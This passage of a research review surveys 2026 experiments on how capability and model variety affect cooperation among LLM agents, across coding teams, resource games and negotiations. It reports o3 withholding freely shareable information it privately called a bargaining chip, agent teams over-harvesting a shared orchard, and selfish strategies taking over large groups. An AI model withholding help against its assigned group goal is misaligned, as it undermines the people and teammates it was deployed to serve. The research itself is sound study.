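The results were less clear when Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Agents submitted their changes as pull requests, which are proposals to add code to the shared version. The 80-agent groups made 876 proposals with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but the large majority were not added, often because they conflicted with one another.

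Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their proposals accepted, but largely by avoiding one another. Most agents kept to files they had written almost entirely themselves. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted, although it belongs to Anthropic's mid-range line. Giving the agents set roles or a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. Keeping to separate files prevents clashes but only works for jobs that agents can divide cleanly.

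### Free help that some capable models withhold

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) looked for a link between capability and cooperation across several companies' models. They put ten copies of a model in a group and told the copies to maximise the group's revenue. To complete a task, an agent needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents had. Sending information carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy.

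A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total, OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. o3's result shows that a capable model can cooperate badly. Across all eight models tested, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16, but with so small a sample the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link in either direction is still possible.

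Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange to find out why groups failed. o3 reached 95% of the maximum when a program answered every request, so it understood the job. But it reached 15% when a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. In its private reasoning, o3 often described information as a bargaining chip, although there was nothing to bargain for. A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's output.

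Automating the requests should help a group, but it cut o3-mini's performance from 50% to 17%, even though o3-mini had answered about 95% of requests before. The automatic requests may have changed how the agents behaved, so the low scores aren't a pure measure of unwillingness to help. The evidence that o3 was unwilling is stronger because its written reasoning also suggests this.

### One restrained agent among four others

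*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests both a change of model and a change of mix. Five agents play each of two games and cannot talk to each other. In the first game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. In the second, apples grow back only while other apples remain nearby, so picking too many destroys the orchard.

Uniform teams of Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games. In the orchard, each agent averaged 13.5 points, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol, the next best. But these teams eventually stripped the orchard, as every other team did. From the third of five trials on, almost all the copies concluded that leaving apples to regrow was pointless because the other copies would take them.

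Guo and colleagues then put Opus 5.5 in a team with four different models. In the river game, Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any uniform team except the all-Opus 5.5 team, but Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had among its copies. In the orchard, the other four models picked so fast that Opus 5.5 stopped limiting its own picking, and the apples ran out as quickly as they did for the weaker uniform teams.

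One good agent is enough in the river game, where it can clean the river for everyone, but not in the orchard game, where it can't save the orchard from four others. If each model had scored the same in the mixed orchard team as in its uniform team, the average would have been 10.1 points. Opus 5.5's score fell to the level of the others, and only some of them gained slightly, so mixing probably lowered the average. These results come from three maps per game and a single mixed team.

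### Better deals, unevenly shared

In negotiations, capability and variety seem to affect different things. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 buyer-seller negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the best. Before counting the cost of delay, the two sides together achieved 91.0% of the possible gains with the weakest models and 98.9% with the best.

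Capability was less useful for predicting who got those gains. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. When the best models from different companies negotiated, swapping buyer and seller changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Swapping the roles of a stronger and a weaker model from one company changed it by about 17 points. Alibaba's best model was highly capable but the weakest seller against other companies' models.

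A gap in capability can also do harm that a general rise in capability would not. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings in four markets. Two markets used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Because the people and goods were the same in all four markets and the models were assigned at random, the experiment gives unusually clean evidence about the effect of a better agent.

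Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in markets where the median price was $12. These effects nearly cancel if both sides upgrade, leaving the price about 23 cents higher, but if only one side upgrades, the other gets a worse deal. People with Haiku didn't notice this disadvantage and rated their deals about as fair as people with Opus did. Anthropic didn't run a market with only Haiku agents, so the experiment can't show whether mixed markets produced fewer or worse deals overall than their average capability would predict.

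### Separating capability from disposition

Most of these experiments treat newer or larger models as more capable. But developers also train models differently, which can change how cautious, quick or cooperative they are. For example, Anthropic might have trained Mythos 5 to defuse conflicts. If so, a weaker model with the same training could do nearly as well.

Cooperativeness doesn't follow capability in any simple way. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. The models behaved similarly in coordination games, but cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. As OpenAI's and Google's models became more capable over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% for OpenAI's and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's. The 1.5% seems to be the figure for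 GPT-5 Nano, a very small model, so size may explain part of OpenAI's fall. Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative model in these games but one of the two worst in Anthropic's test with incompatible tasks, so cooperation in simple games may not carry over to longer jobs.

Changing a single ability while keeping the same model can avoid this confusion. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models saw histories of different lengths while playing the prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated about 99% of the time with a history length of one and 25% with a length of 80. Gemma 3 12B cooperated 100% of the time at both lengths. The effect of the same improvement in memory therefore depended on the model.

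Researchers can also keep the model and change its instructions. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told models to write either selfish or public-spirited strategies, then mixed these in groups of up to 256. They also simulated users who copied whichever model and attitude earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and left everyone worse off. The models stayed the same, so the decline was not caused by a change in capability.

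But changing the mix of strategies changes average selfishness as well as variety. In one of the games, each contribution to a common pot takes one point from the giver and adds two points to the group's total. The total therefore depends only on the number of contributions, so it is the same whether half the agents always give and the rest never do, or all of them give half the time.

The table shows which comparisons keep one factor fixed, and what may have changed along with the factor of interest.

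| Comparison | What changes | What stays fixed | What may change with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, levels 2 and 4 | Identical or different models | Learning | Spread of dispositions |
| Anthropic, incompatible tasks | Model | Variety, at zero | Training, caution and speed |
| Yadav and colleagues | Model | Variety, at zero | Training and willingness to help |
| Anthropic, traded belongings | Each person's model | People and goods | Negotiating style |
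| *The Memory Curse* | Length of history | Model | Amount of text to read |
| Willis and colleagues | Share of selfish strategies | Models | Average selfishness |

Adding a different model to a uniform group usually changes the group's average capability as well as its variety. To isolate the effect of mixing, a study must compare the mixed group with a uniform group of each model. Similarly, a study of driverless cars in human traffic must compare mixed traffic with all-human and all-driverless traffic.

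Capability can also change variety directly. More accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, so if a company upgrades all its agents, they may fail less often overall but more often at the same time. Models of different sizes can also behave alike, as when the larger and smaller sellers settled on nearly the same high price.

The ALEM survival game allows the most direct comparison of the effects of capability and variety. Replacing a uniform team of Gemma 4 31B with one of Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the coordination score by 8.7 points, while mixing models lowered it by 3.3 on average. Choosing a better model therefore mattered more than avoiding a mixture in that case. But judging by the uniform teams' averages, GPT-5.4 scored only about 4.3 with its own copies. That is less than half the 8.8 scored by Gemma, a much smaller model that people can run on their own computers. A company that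 picked its agents by general capability could easily have chosen the worse team.
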